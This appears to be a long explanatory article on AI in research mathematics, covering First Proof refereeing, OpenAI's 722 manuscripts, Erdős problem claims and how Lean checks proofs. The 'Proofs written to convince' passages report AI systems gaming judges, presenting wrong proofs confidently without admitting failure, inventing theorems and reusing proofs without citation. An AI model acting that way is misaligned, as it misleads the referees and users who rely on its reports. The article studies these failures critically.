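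ChatGPT's error on Problem 5 was harder to see. The problem asks whether a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. The hard part is proving a property for every starting point. ChatGPT cited a result as if it covered every starting point, but the result holds only for almost all of them. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint this mistake. On the same problem, ProofCouncil found a correct proof that differed from the contributors' own and included a stronger intermediate result. All three referees called the proof essentially flawless.

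Missing citations annoyed the referees as much as the mathematics did. Problem 2 was a variant of a result Richard Schwartz published in 2025 on how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Two of them, ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness, followed it line by line in places, even keeping his labels T, B, D and H, and never cited his paper. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the lack of citations "egregious". The referees flagged missing or false references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions.

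Even good solutions were tiring to read. One referee described a passing proof of Problem 6 as the known argument "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". On Problem 8, ProofCouncil presented a fact as known when it isn't in the literature. After spending a lot of time on it, the referees thought it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. Williams told Scientific American that grading such solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Moskowitz reports that Mohammed Abouzaid, another organiser, considered "how hard it is to check these solutions" one of the main findings.

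### The third round

Thirty reviewers graded AI solutions to a third set of ten problems at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9. The human proofs of these problems were up to 12 pages long. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the five systems tested and explains that reviewers now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. An unanswered problem scored zero, so a system did better by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong proof.

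ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems. Astra without a harness solved seven, and another harness, MerLean, solved four. Anthropic supplied Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5. It solved three problems and left five unanswered. Humanize, which uses the downloadable model Kimi K3, solved none.

*From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the rounds because the problems and the scoring both changed. The rise from five passes to seven for OpenAI's model alone is still encouraging, and the cost fell from $117 to $36. Readability improved less. First Proof (2026) reported that reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and gave a third of ProofCouncil's solutions negative average scores for exposition.

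### Proofs written to convince

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who helped lead the UCLA team, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad writing used to reveal terrible mathematicians, but that AI "has broken that signal". He also warns that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal".

Training could make this worse. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a human or machine judge accepts its proof. If the judge misses certain kinds of error, proofs with those errors get the same reward as correct ones, and training makes both more common. The AI graders that gave weak solutions too many marks at the 2026 USAMO would be judges of this kind.

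Choosing among many attempts, which raised the olympiad scores, can have the same effect without any training. Suppose a harness makes 20 independent attempts at a problem its model can't solve, and its checker rejects 90% of wrong proofs. The chance that at least one wrong proof passes is about 88%. The human referee then sees only a proof that the checker wrongly accepted.

The failures in First Proof fit this account. A hurried judge might accept an invented theorem credited to a real author, or an irrelevant citation in place of a crucial step. But the failures don't prove that training taught the models to persuade. Human papers often use the phrase "by standard arguments", and a model may reproduce it where it is likely to occur. The instructions may matter too. OpenAI's prompt told ChatGPT not to return "until a complete proof is achieved", and the editors' summaries mention no admission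 of failure in any of its five unsuccessful solutions. ProofCouncil, by contrast, made clear that it had not proved Problem 4. Siege left five problems unanswered in the third round, which suggests that a system can hold back a doubtful proof when its developers and the scoring encourage it.

The best reply to the worry is that referees found errors in confident solutions in every round, including ChatGPT's subtle misuse of "almost everywhere", and usually agreed on rejections. But this is limited evidence. Several referees compared the AI's argument with the contributor's, which isn't possible for an open problem. In the second round, Momus tried to prove the wrong answer to two problems, and anyone who knows the right answer can easily reject such a proof. The verdicts also reflect only the errors that referees found, so the scores can't show how many they missed.

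Some researchers hope to have machines do part of the refereeing. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests AI proof graders against the referees' verdicts from the second round. On the organisers' advice, it leaves out one of the four systems because that system's proofs contained so many errors.

### The 722 manuscripts

In the second round, thirty referees spent two days on 39 solutions. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on October 6. In August it had released just ten results, none of them peer-reviewed (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

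An unreleased model produced the manuscripts, which OpenAI sorted into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The claimed results include full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems covered and special cases of another 27%. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

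Three manuscripts were withdrawn over a sign error, leaving 719. OpenAI's repository lists Lean proofs for the main results of 300 of them, or 42%, according to The Indian Express. Leech and colleagues noted on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The formalized results include one of the most striking, from a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. Human referees have to check the other 419 manuscripts by reading them.

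OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts within days. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) relays a description of the changes as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, so not all 14 contained a false step. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, while a later Infobae article credits outside experts. The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised are 2.4% of the release, but that counts only what people caught in a few days, and the number of faulty manuscripts could be much higher.

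Other errors could spread between manuscripts as the sign error did. A 62-page paper in the release asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other results from the same release. If each of the three proofs independently had a 90% chance of being right, the probability that the final theorem had a sound proof would be 0.9³, or about 73%. Referees would do well to start with the manuscripts that others rely on.

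### How mathematicians responded

Some were delighted, including Michael Douglas of Harvard, who said the day of the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. The news was painful for Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist. According to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, he found that the release covered 16 problems he had worked on for years, and wept so loudly that he woke his daughter.

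Mathematicians' opinions of the manuscripts varied. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious, and worries about the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better. Melissa Lee of Monash University says in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

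Most of the criticism was about how OpenAI published the results. The Association for Human Mathematics said that releasing over 700 files at once showed power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, objected in The Indian Express to asking researchers for the "unpaid labour" of checking text that may not have been written for people to read. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Sutherland wanted it to publish the thousands of problems on which the model failed, which would let a referee judge how often the model's attempts succeed in a given area.

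OpenAI warned that unformalized results might contain errors and described the manuscripts as raw research data. It promised to fund workshops and conferences to help mathematicians interpret the manuscripts. It also consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel set up in September, but the panel has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

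### How many hours of refereeing

By a rough calculation, refereeing the 719 manuscripts would take 6,471 hours, assuming one referee per manuscript and nine hours each (the middle of the range that Greiffenhagen's interviewees gave).

First Proof suggests a slower pace. If its 30 referees worked eight hours on each of the two days, they spent 480 hours on 39 solutions, or about 12 hours per solution. The solutions could be up to 12 pages long, so this is at least one hour per page for all the referees combined. OpenAI's manuscripts run from short notes to the 199-page paper. The second row of the table assumes an average of 30 pages, which is a guess.

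| Assumption | Hours for all 719 manuscripts | Hours for the 419 without Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|
| One referee, nine hours per manuscript | 6,471 | 3,771 |
| First Proof's pace, 30 pages per manuscript | 21,570 | 12,570 |

If each volunteer gave 100 hours a year, 38 to 216 volunteers could finish the work in a year. Overlap between manuscripts in the same family should reduce the time needed, while unclear writing and missing citations would increase it. For comparison, the 48 experts who graded AI proofs of university-level problems for the *QEDBENCH* (2026) test needed more than 1,000 hours in total. Even if reading a manuscript takes only nine hours, that is three times the ChatGPT Pro time that OpenAI gives for an average result.

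Finding referees is harder than paying them. At an assumed 100 dollars an hour, the largest figure in the table comes to about 2.2 million dollars, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily pay. But each manuscript needs a reader from its own specialty, and those people also have to referee everything else in the field. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 of the number theory manuscripts. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him, and that only one of these had a Lean proof.

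## Is the result new? The Erdős problems claim of October 2025

The organisers of First Proof set problems that they believed had no solution online. Within days of the first round's start, somebody found part of a solution to the problem set by Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that it was in an archived copy of Hairer's website, where he had overlooked it. Checking everything other mathematicians have written is much harder than checking one's own work. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems, but other people had already published all ten solutions, some decades earlier.

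### What "open" means on erdosproblems.com

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed problems throughout them and his letters, often with a cash prize. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved, so in 2023 he started collecting them on a website, erdosproblems.com, mainly for his own use. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, ChatGPT wrote the site's code. Bloom also worked out the most sensible version of any problem that Erdős had stated unclearly. In August 2025 he added a comment section, where amateurs were soon discussing problems with professionals. By October 17, 2026, the database held 1,221 problems, 645 of them open, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

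On Bloom's site, "open" means that he doesn't know of a solution, whereas mathematicians usually use the word to mean that nobody has solved the problem. Bloom warns readers that he may have missed papers and advises them to search for themselves before putting much effort into a problem.

Papers that solve an Erdős problem are easy to miss. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, worked on what is now problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem. He eventually found that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", doesn't identify which of the hundreds of problems it solves. Sawhney tells this story in a chapter he wrote with Mark Sellke for *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved, and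 some of the proofs were already years old.

### The announcement

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney was browsing the site when he noticed problem 339, which looked too easy to be unsolved. The problem is about a set of whole numbers for which every large number is a sum of at most r members. The squares are such a set, with r = 4. The question is whether the sums of exactly r different members must make up more than a vanishing fraction of all whole numbers. It comes from a 100-page paper by Erdős and Ronald Graham that lists many other problems and has about 700 citations, so searching the papers that cite it would have taken a person a very long time. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, and it found the solution on the first try.

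Sawhney contacted Sellke, who was on leave from his university post to work at OpenAI. They ran GPT-5 on every problem the site listed as open. For each one, they gave it a link or a screenshot and asked it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. They also used GPT-5 to filter the answers. The references it supplied were generally accurate and easy to check by hand, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

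This turned up published solutions to ten problems: 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, the second part of 883, 903, 1043 and 1079. Sellke and his OpenAI colleague Sébastien Bubeck announced on X that they had found solutions to ten problems listed as open, and partial progress on eleven more. Sawhney and Sellke's later account lists ten partial results and, separately, a corrected misprint in problem 1041, which may have been the eleventh item.

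The phrase "listed as open" was accurate, but "found solutions" could mean either finding them in the literature or working them out. According to The Decoder, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrongly described the problems as unsolved, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had been open for decades.

Bloom replied on October 17 that this badly misrepresented what had happened, because GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun of Meta said that OpenAI had fallen for its own hype. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

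### Problem 1043

For one of the ten, Problem 1043, a solution was in print for more than 60 years without anyone connecting it to the problem. The problem concerns polynomials whose leading coefficient is 1, such as z² − 1, where z is a complex number and so corresponds to a point in the plane. The points where the polynomial's value has size at most 1 form a region, and dropping each of them perpendicularly onto a straight line gives the region's shadow on that line. In 1958, Erdős and two co-authors asked whether there is always some line on which the shadow is at most 2 units long.

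Simple examples suggest that there is. For z², z³ and so on, the region is a disc of radius 1, and its shadow on every line is exactly 2 units long. For z² − 1, the region is a figure of eight about 2.83 units long but only 1 unit wide, so its shadow on a line across its width is 1 unit long.

The answer is nevertheless no, as Christian Pommerenke showed with a star with five equal spokes. If the spokes are shorter than the fifth root of 4, about 1.32, some polynomial of the right kind has a region that contains the star. The star's shortest shadow is its height when one spoke points straight up, or the spoke length times 1 + cos 36°. At the limiting length, this is 1.3195 × 1.8090, or about 2.387. A star with spokes just short of that limit therefore gives a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 on every line.

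Pommerenke published this in 1961. His paper solved several of the 16 problems posed in the 1958 paper, but it dealt with this one in a brief remark between two theorems. Even the reviewer of his paper for MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's database of reviews, overlooked the remark. Most of the supporting work was in another paper, published in German in 1959. GPT-5 found the remark, then translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

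The solution to Problem 515 was hard to find for a different reason. A 1984 paper proved a more general result about a wider class of functions without mentioning Erdős or his problem, so searching for the words of the problem would probably not have found it.

### Which check failed

Pommerenke's proof was correct, and a journal had published it, so neither a referee checking its validity nor a check in Lean would have found an error. Sawhney and Sellke checked whether the papers really solved the problems, which was what mattered for their project. The announcement failed because Weil assumed that nobody had a solution if Bloom knew of none, a mistake that one message to Bloom would have prevented.

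Finding lost solutions is still useful because it saves mathematicians from spending months on a question that somebody settled long ago. Bloom wrote that GPT-5 had been very helpful for searching the literature and that the results had improved his site. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao thinks the most immediate use of AI in mathematics is speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, rather than solving the hardest open problems.

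GPT-5 gave references for the ten problems, so anyone could see that the solutions were old. An AI system can also reproduce a published proof without citing it. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes how two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, it produced an elegant proof of half the answer, and they proved the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon of Princeton University had posted the full answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his. When asked in a new conversation what it knew about the question, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper. A literature search has to be a separate step, because a model may not cite the source of a proof it has just written.

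### Keeping a public record

Soon after the October episode, Bloom, Tao and others began to report unsuccessful searches on the site. If GPT-5 and other models can't find an existing solution to a problem, readers have some reason to think that there isn't one. Sawhney and Sellke call this a "soft certificate". A failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists, but it is stronger evidence than it was before, because the same kind of search found ten solutions that Bloom had missed.

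Tao also set up a public wiki that records what AI has contributed to each Erdős problem, sorted by category. In February 2026, Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to the solved list since October, according to this record, mostly by searching the literature. *From Solvers to Research* describes the wiki as a register of very different kinds of activity, which makes it a poor measure of how often AI succeeds. Another survey, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), collected 50 claims that AI had settled an open problem, 14 of them explicitly about Erdős problems, but cautions that this isn't a definitive count of problems AI has solved.

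A count of successes means little without the number of attempts, so Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven started a public log of AI attempts, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*. It includes failures and has a separate label for attempts that only reproduce a known result. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports a success rate of one to two percent in the log.

### Solutions that turned out to be old

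The most persistent problem has been solutions that seemed new until someone found them in earlier literature. Early on 25 December 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, posted a proof for problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. He wrote that he believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem on its own before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that he had now "fallen for this twice" and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully.

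People took longer to find out that the solution to Problem 397 was not new. Google DeepMind's research agent found a simple counterexample in December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a formalization tool from the company Harmonic, later found the same one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that people then discovered the problem was essentially one that China had used in 2012 to select its team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so research papers were the wrong place to look for an earlier solution.

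Problem 281 is harder to classify. The software engineer Neel Somani solved it with GPT-5.2 Pro, and Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. The theorem already had a proof, but the argument was new, judging by Tao's description of it as "rather different" from previous proofs.

Supposedly open problems other than Erdős's also turn out to have published solutions. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, lost an entry when a second review found the answer already in the literature. The entry came from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list of open problems in group theory.

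### Google DeepMind's test of 700 problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how many AI solutions pass checking. From December 2 to 9, 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia is built on Gemini Deep Think and includes a second AI component that reads each proposed solution and tries to reject wrong ones.

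That component left 212 answers. Mathematicians on the team, most of them not experts in the relevant areas, quickly reduced these to 27 candidates. Specialists then examined the candidates closely and consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new. The team could not give a definite mark to 12 of the 212 answers, for example because the question was open-ended.

| Stage | Number remaining |
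|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the AI check | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the problem Erdős intended | 13 |
| Not found in earlier work | 4 |

Of the 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were correct, but 50 of them answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, which often made the problem trivial. Some problem statements contained mistakes from the website or from Erdős's own papers. More often the cause was an ambiguous technical term, such as "convolution", which can refer to two different operations. Bloom's site explains which meaning it uses, but the team hadn't given Aletheia those explanations, so better instructions might have avoided many of the 50 cases.

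Instructions wouldn't have helped with problem 75. Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem, which the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. The team learned that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper only after asking outside experts.

Of the 13 answers that remained, nine were already known. In five cases, Aletheia found and cited an existing solution. In the other four, it worked out a solution that people later found in the literature. The team read the agent's reasoning logs to check that it hadn't copied these solutions, but couldn't rule out that Gemini had learned them in training. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism".

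Feng and colleagues were surprised that the longest and hardest part of the work was finding out whether solutions were already known and whether they answered the intended problem. At one point they had nine apparently new solutions. That number fell as they searched the literature, when they showed the results privately to outside experts, and again after they published them. Each time, it fell because of earlier work in the literature, not because of a mathematical error. *From Solvers to Research* still gives an earlier count of five new solutions and eight known ones.

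They also explain why this happens much more often with AI than with human work. A mathematician who notices an easy solution to a minor problem may never publish it, or may mention it in passing without knowing that Erdős had asked. Problem 1089, for example, was answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised that they had solved an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had also found the four remaining solutions years ago and never written them up. The easier a result is, the more likely it is to be buried in a remark or left unpublished, and so the harder it is to certify as new.

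The team thought none of the four solutions would make a research paper on its own. The solutions to problems 654 and 1040 each answer only one part of a problem with several parts. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from existing results. Only the solution to problem 1051 seemed of somewhat wider interest, and the team later extended it into a paper with the help of AI.

The same two questions, whether the answer is new and whether it answers the right problem, came up again in May 2026. Another Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, with formal proofs in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine formal statements come from seven problems, only four of which are unambiguously resolved. The answer to problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one reading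 and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open. For problem 138, the agent settled only a variant, though Erdős had also posed that variant.

### Results that survived

Some AI solutions have held up. On January 4, 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and Aristotle checked the proof formally. Nobody has found an earlier solution. Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously by AI", in the spirit of the version the site's users had reconstructed, but added that people had found similar results with similar proofs. Barreto has stressed that the argument closely follows earlier human work, apparently Carl Pomerance's.

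That fits a pattern Tao described the same month, in which solutions tended to be less difficult or novel the more of the work AI did. Solutions that AI produced entirely on its own were short and mostly used standard techniques, and in many cases a very similar result had already been published. The more complicated and original solutions came from people and AI tools working together.

OpenAI's result of May 20, 2026, differed from the earlier cases. An internal model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which most mathematicians had believed. It concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians examined the proof and published their comments with it. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close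 to that".

This result was also much easier to confirm as new, because specialists had worked on the problem for decades and published many partial results, so a full solution would almost certainly have been noticed. The same applies to problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Price and Barreto worked on it with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University and others, who together knew the field well, and the group published the solution in May 2026.

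### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had criticised the use of his whole list as a test of AI, because many of the problems were obscure and turned out to have easy solutions. For Epoch AI's benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős*, released in September 2026, he chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August, looking for the most interesting and apparently most difficult. A problem qualified only if a human solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Most had attracted much attention over the past few decades, so a forgotten solution is much less likely than for problem 333, though Bloom still can't guarantee that none exists. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before then.

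Each problem has a formal statement in Lean, which a model must prove or disprove. Software checks that the submission is a complete proof of that exact statement. The models have no internet access but can search a snapshot of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of 300 dollars and 72 hours. Epoch AI reports both failures and successes.

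Of the first five models tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It disproved problem 74 and proved problem 126, for a score of 3%. The others, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, scored zero. In extra attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra also solved problems 1, 548 and 571. The benchmark run and the extra attempts cost more than 220,000 dollars in total.

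Problem 1 is probably the oldest open problem on the site, since Erdős dated it to 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before Astra's had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be made as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false.

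Even for these problems, the proof of a new theorem may contain few new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a solution can recombine familiar techniques, and that experts need time to tell a significant idea from a repackaged one. After a first look, they think Astra's two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same argument, while its six disproofs of problem 74 include three distinct arguments.

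According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Epoch AI can leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends, so that published solutions don't inflate the model's score.

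## How Lean checks a proof

Astra answered Erdős's 1931 problem with a Lean proof, so Epoch AI could use software instead of a referee to check whether the answer was valid. The software follows the same procedure for a conjecture like this as for 2 + 2 = 4.

### Statements as types

Programming languages sort data into types. The number 7 belongs to the type of whole numbers, and the word "hello" to the type of text. Many languages check types before a program runs. If a function requires a number and the programmer gives it a word, the check fails with an error message. The check only compares the type the function requires with the type it was given.

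Lean uses the same kind of check for mathematics. It treats every statement as a type and every proof of that statement as a term of that type. A term is any expression in the language, such as 7 or 3 + 4. The statement 2 + 2 = 4 is a type whose terms are its proofs, and 2 = 3 is a type with no terms. According to Lean's tutorial, proving a theorem means writing a term whose type is the theorem, and checking the proof means checking that the term has that type. Logicians call this match between statements and types the Curry–Howard correspondence.

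Each kind of statement has its own kind of proof.

| Statement | What a proof of it is |
|---|---|
| If P, then Q | A function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q |
| P and Q | A proof of P together with a proof of Q |
| Every number n has some property | A function that takes any number n and returns a proof that n has the property |
| Some number k has some property | A particular number together with a proof that it has the property |

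Lean can't confirm that a statement is true from the statement alone. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2020), Buzzard explained that a proof that 2 is even needs an idea from the author, namely a number k for which 2 = 2 × k. Here k is 1, but for a research problem, finding the right object may be most of the work.

A proved theorem works like a function in later proofs. Suppose a library contains the theorem that every multiple of six is even. To use it on 12, an author supplies the number 12 and a proof that 12 is a multiple of six, and gets back a proof that 12 is even. The author can't use it on 10, because there is no proof that 10 is a multiple of six.

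The same check would have caught ChatGPT's error on Problem 5 of First Proof, because a result about almost all starting points and a result about every starting point have different types in Lean. It would also have caught the invented theorems, since Lean reports an error when a proof uses an undefined name.

### From text to verdict

People rarely write proof terms by hand, because the steps are tiny. Buzzard estimates in Quanta Magazine's *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* that expanding (x + y)² into x² + 2xy + y² from the axioms takes about 20 lines. People use tactics instead. A tactic is a command, such as "replace this expression with that one", that makes Lean build part of the term. AI systems write the same commands.

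Lean's reference manual describes how Lean gets from this text to a verdict. The main steps are:

1. The parser reads the text and works out its grammatical structure.
2. The elaborator runs the tactics and fills in whatever the author left out. The result is a complete proof term in a much simpler core language.
3. The kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement of the theorem. If they match, later proofs can use the theorem.

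The kernel can unfold definitions and carry out calculations while it compares the two types, so they can match even if they are written differently. For example, it accepts that 3 + 3 = 6 because both sides unfold to "the next number after" applied six times to zero.

The kernel checks only the term itself, regardless of where it came from, just as someone checking a completed sudoku looks only at the grid. If a bug in a tactic or nonsense from an AI system produces a term with the wrong type, the kernel rejects it, so the mistake wastes time but doesn't produce a false theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, explains that a tactic can be as complicated as its author likes without adding to what a reader has to trust, because it must still produce a term for the kernel to check. Computer scientists call this design the de Bruijn criterion.

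All of this depends on the kernel being correct, so its developers keep it small. Buzzard suggests a computer scientist who worries about bugs in it should read the code. The official kernel is a C++ program, and other programmers have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself.

The elaborator's mistakes can still matter in one place, the theorem's statement, which it translates along with the proof. If it mistranslates the statement, the kernel could check a valid proof of a different statement.

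### The sum of two even numbers

The Lean code below proves that the sum of two even numbers is even. It adapts an example from Lean's tutorial and follows the ordinary proof, in which the two numbers are 2a and 2b.

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_plus_even (x y : Nat) (hx : IsEven x) (hy : IsEven y) :
    IsEven (x + y) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hx
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hy
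  refine ⟨a + b, ?_⟩
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line defines a number n as even if there is a number k with n = 2 × k. `Nat` is the type of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, `Prop` is the type of statements, `∃` means "there is", and `*` means "times".

The next two lines state the theorem and name it `even_plus_even`. The theorem takes two numbers, x and y, a proof `hx` that x is even, and a proof `hy` that y is even. The conclusion, that x + y is even, comes after the last colon. Tactics follow the word `by`.

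| Tactic | What it does | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|
| `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hx` | Takes the proof that x is even apart into a number a and the fact `ha`, which is x = 2 * a | x + y is even |
| `obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hy` | Does the same for y, giving b and the fact `hb`, which is y = 2 * b | x + y is even |
| `refine ⟨a + b, ?_⟩` | Offers a + b as half of x + y and leaves the proof of this for the next line | x + y = 2 * (a + b) |
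| `rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]` | Replaces x with 2 * a and y with 2 * b, then multiplies out the right-hand side using a library theorem called `Nat.mul_add` | Nothing |

After the last replacement, both sides of the equation are 2 * a + 2 * b. The `rw` tactic (short for "rewrite") automatically finishes a proof when the two sides are identical.

The elaborator turns these four lines into a term. The real one is longer and harder to read, but it has this outline, in which `e` stands for the proof of the equation x + y = 2 * (a + b):

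```lean
Exists.elim hx (fun a ha =>
  Exists.elim hy (fun b hb =>
    Exists.intro (a + b) e))
```

`Exists.elim` takes apart a "there is" proof, and `Exists.intro` builds a new one from a number and a proof that the number works. The kernel checks the innermost part of the term first. Since `e` proves that x + y = 2 * (a + b), the last line proves that there is a k with x + y = 2 * k. By the definition in the first line of the code, this means that x + y is even. The type of the term matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts it.

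### A false step

The Lean version of the careless solver's mistake, writing 2a for both numbers, is to offer a + a as half of x + y:

```lean
  refine ⟨a + a, ?_⟩
```

If the rest of the proof stays the same, the last tactic makes its replacements and gets stuck. Lean reports an error, "unsolved goals", and displays the equation that it still needs, with the symbol ⊢ in front:

```lean
⊢ 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * a + 2 * a
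```

The two sides differ, so `rw` can't finish the proof. The equation holds only if a and b are equal, which shows the author what went wrong. Using the letter a for both halves in the code wouldn't hide the mistake, because Lean would treat the second a as a new variable and mark the first with a dagger in its display.

Suppose a bug made `rw` report success and supply a proof that 2 * a + 2 * b equals itself. The kernel would compare that statement with the one to be proved, find b where there should be an a, and reject the term.

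The error means only that this proof failed. The theorem is true, since the sum of two even numbers is always even. Lean can sometimes show that a very simple statement is false. For example, if an author asks the tactic `decide` to prove that 1 is not equal to 1, Lean reports that the proposition is false. For a research problem, a failed proof usually doesn't show whether the statement is false.

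### Axioms

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without a proof, and anyone can add one with a single line of code. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), an introduction to Lean for programmers, adds the axiom 2 = 3 and uses it to prove that 2 + 2 = 6. One tactic replaces each 2 with a 3, which leaves 3 + 3 = 6, and the next finishes the proof by calculation. Lean raises no error because every step follows from the axiom. Since the axiom contradicts ordinary arithmetic, it can be used to prove any statement.

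Most Lean mathematics uses only three axioms, which Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual, describes as known to be consistent:

- `propext` says that two statements are equal if each implies the other. For any number n, "n is even" and "n + 1 is odd" are true in exactly the same cases, so a proof can swap one for the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat different objects as the same. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 13 are the same hour. Course notes from Lean Forward explain that Lean builds the integers and the real numbers in this way.
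- `Classical.choice` supplies a member of any type that has at least one, without saying how to find it. It also implies that every statement is either true or false, which mathematicians rely on when they prove something by contradiction.

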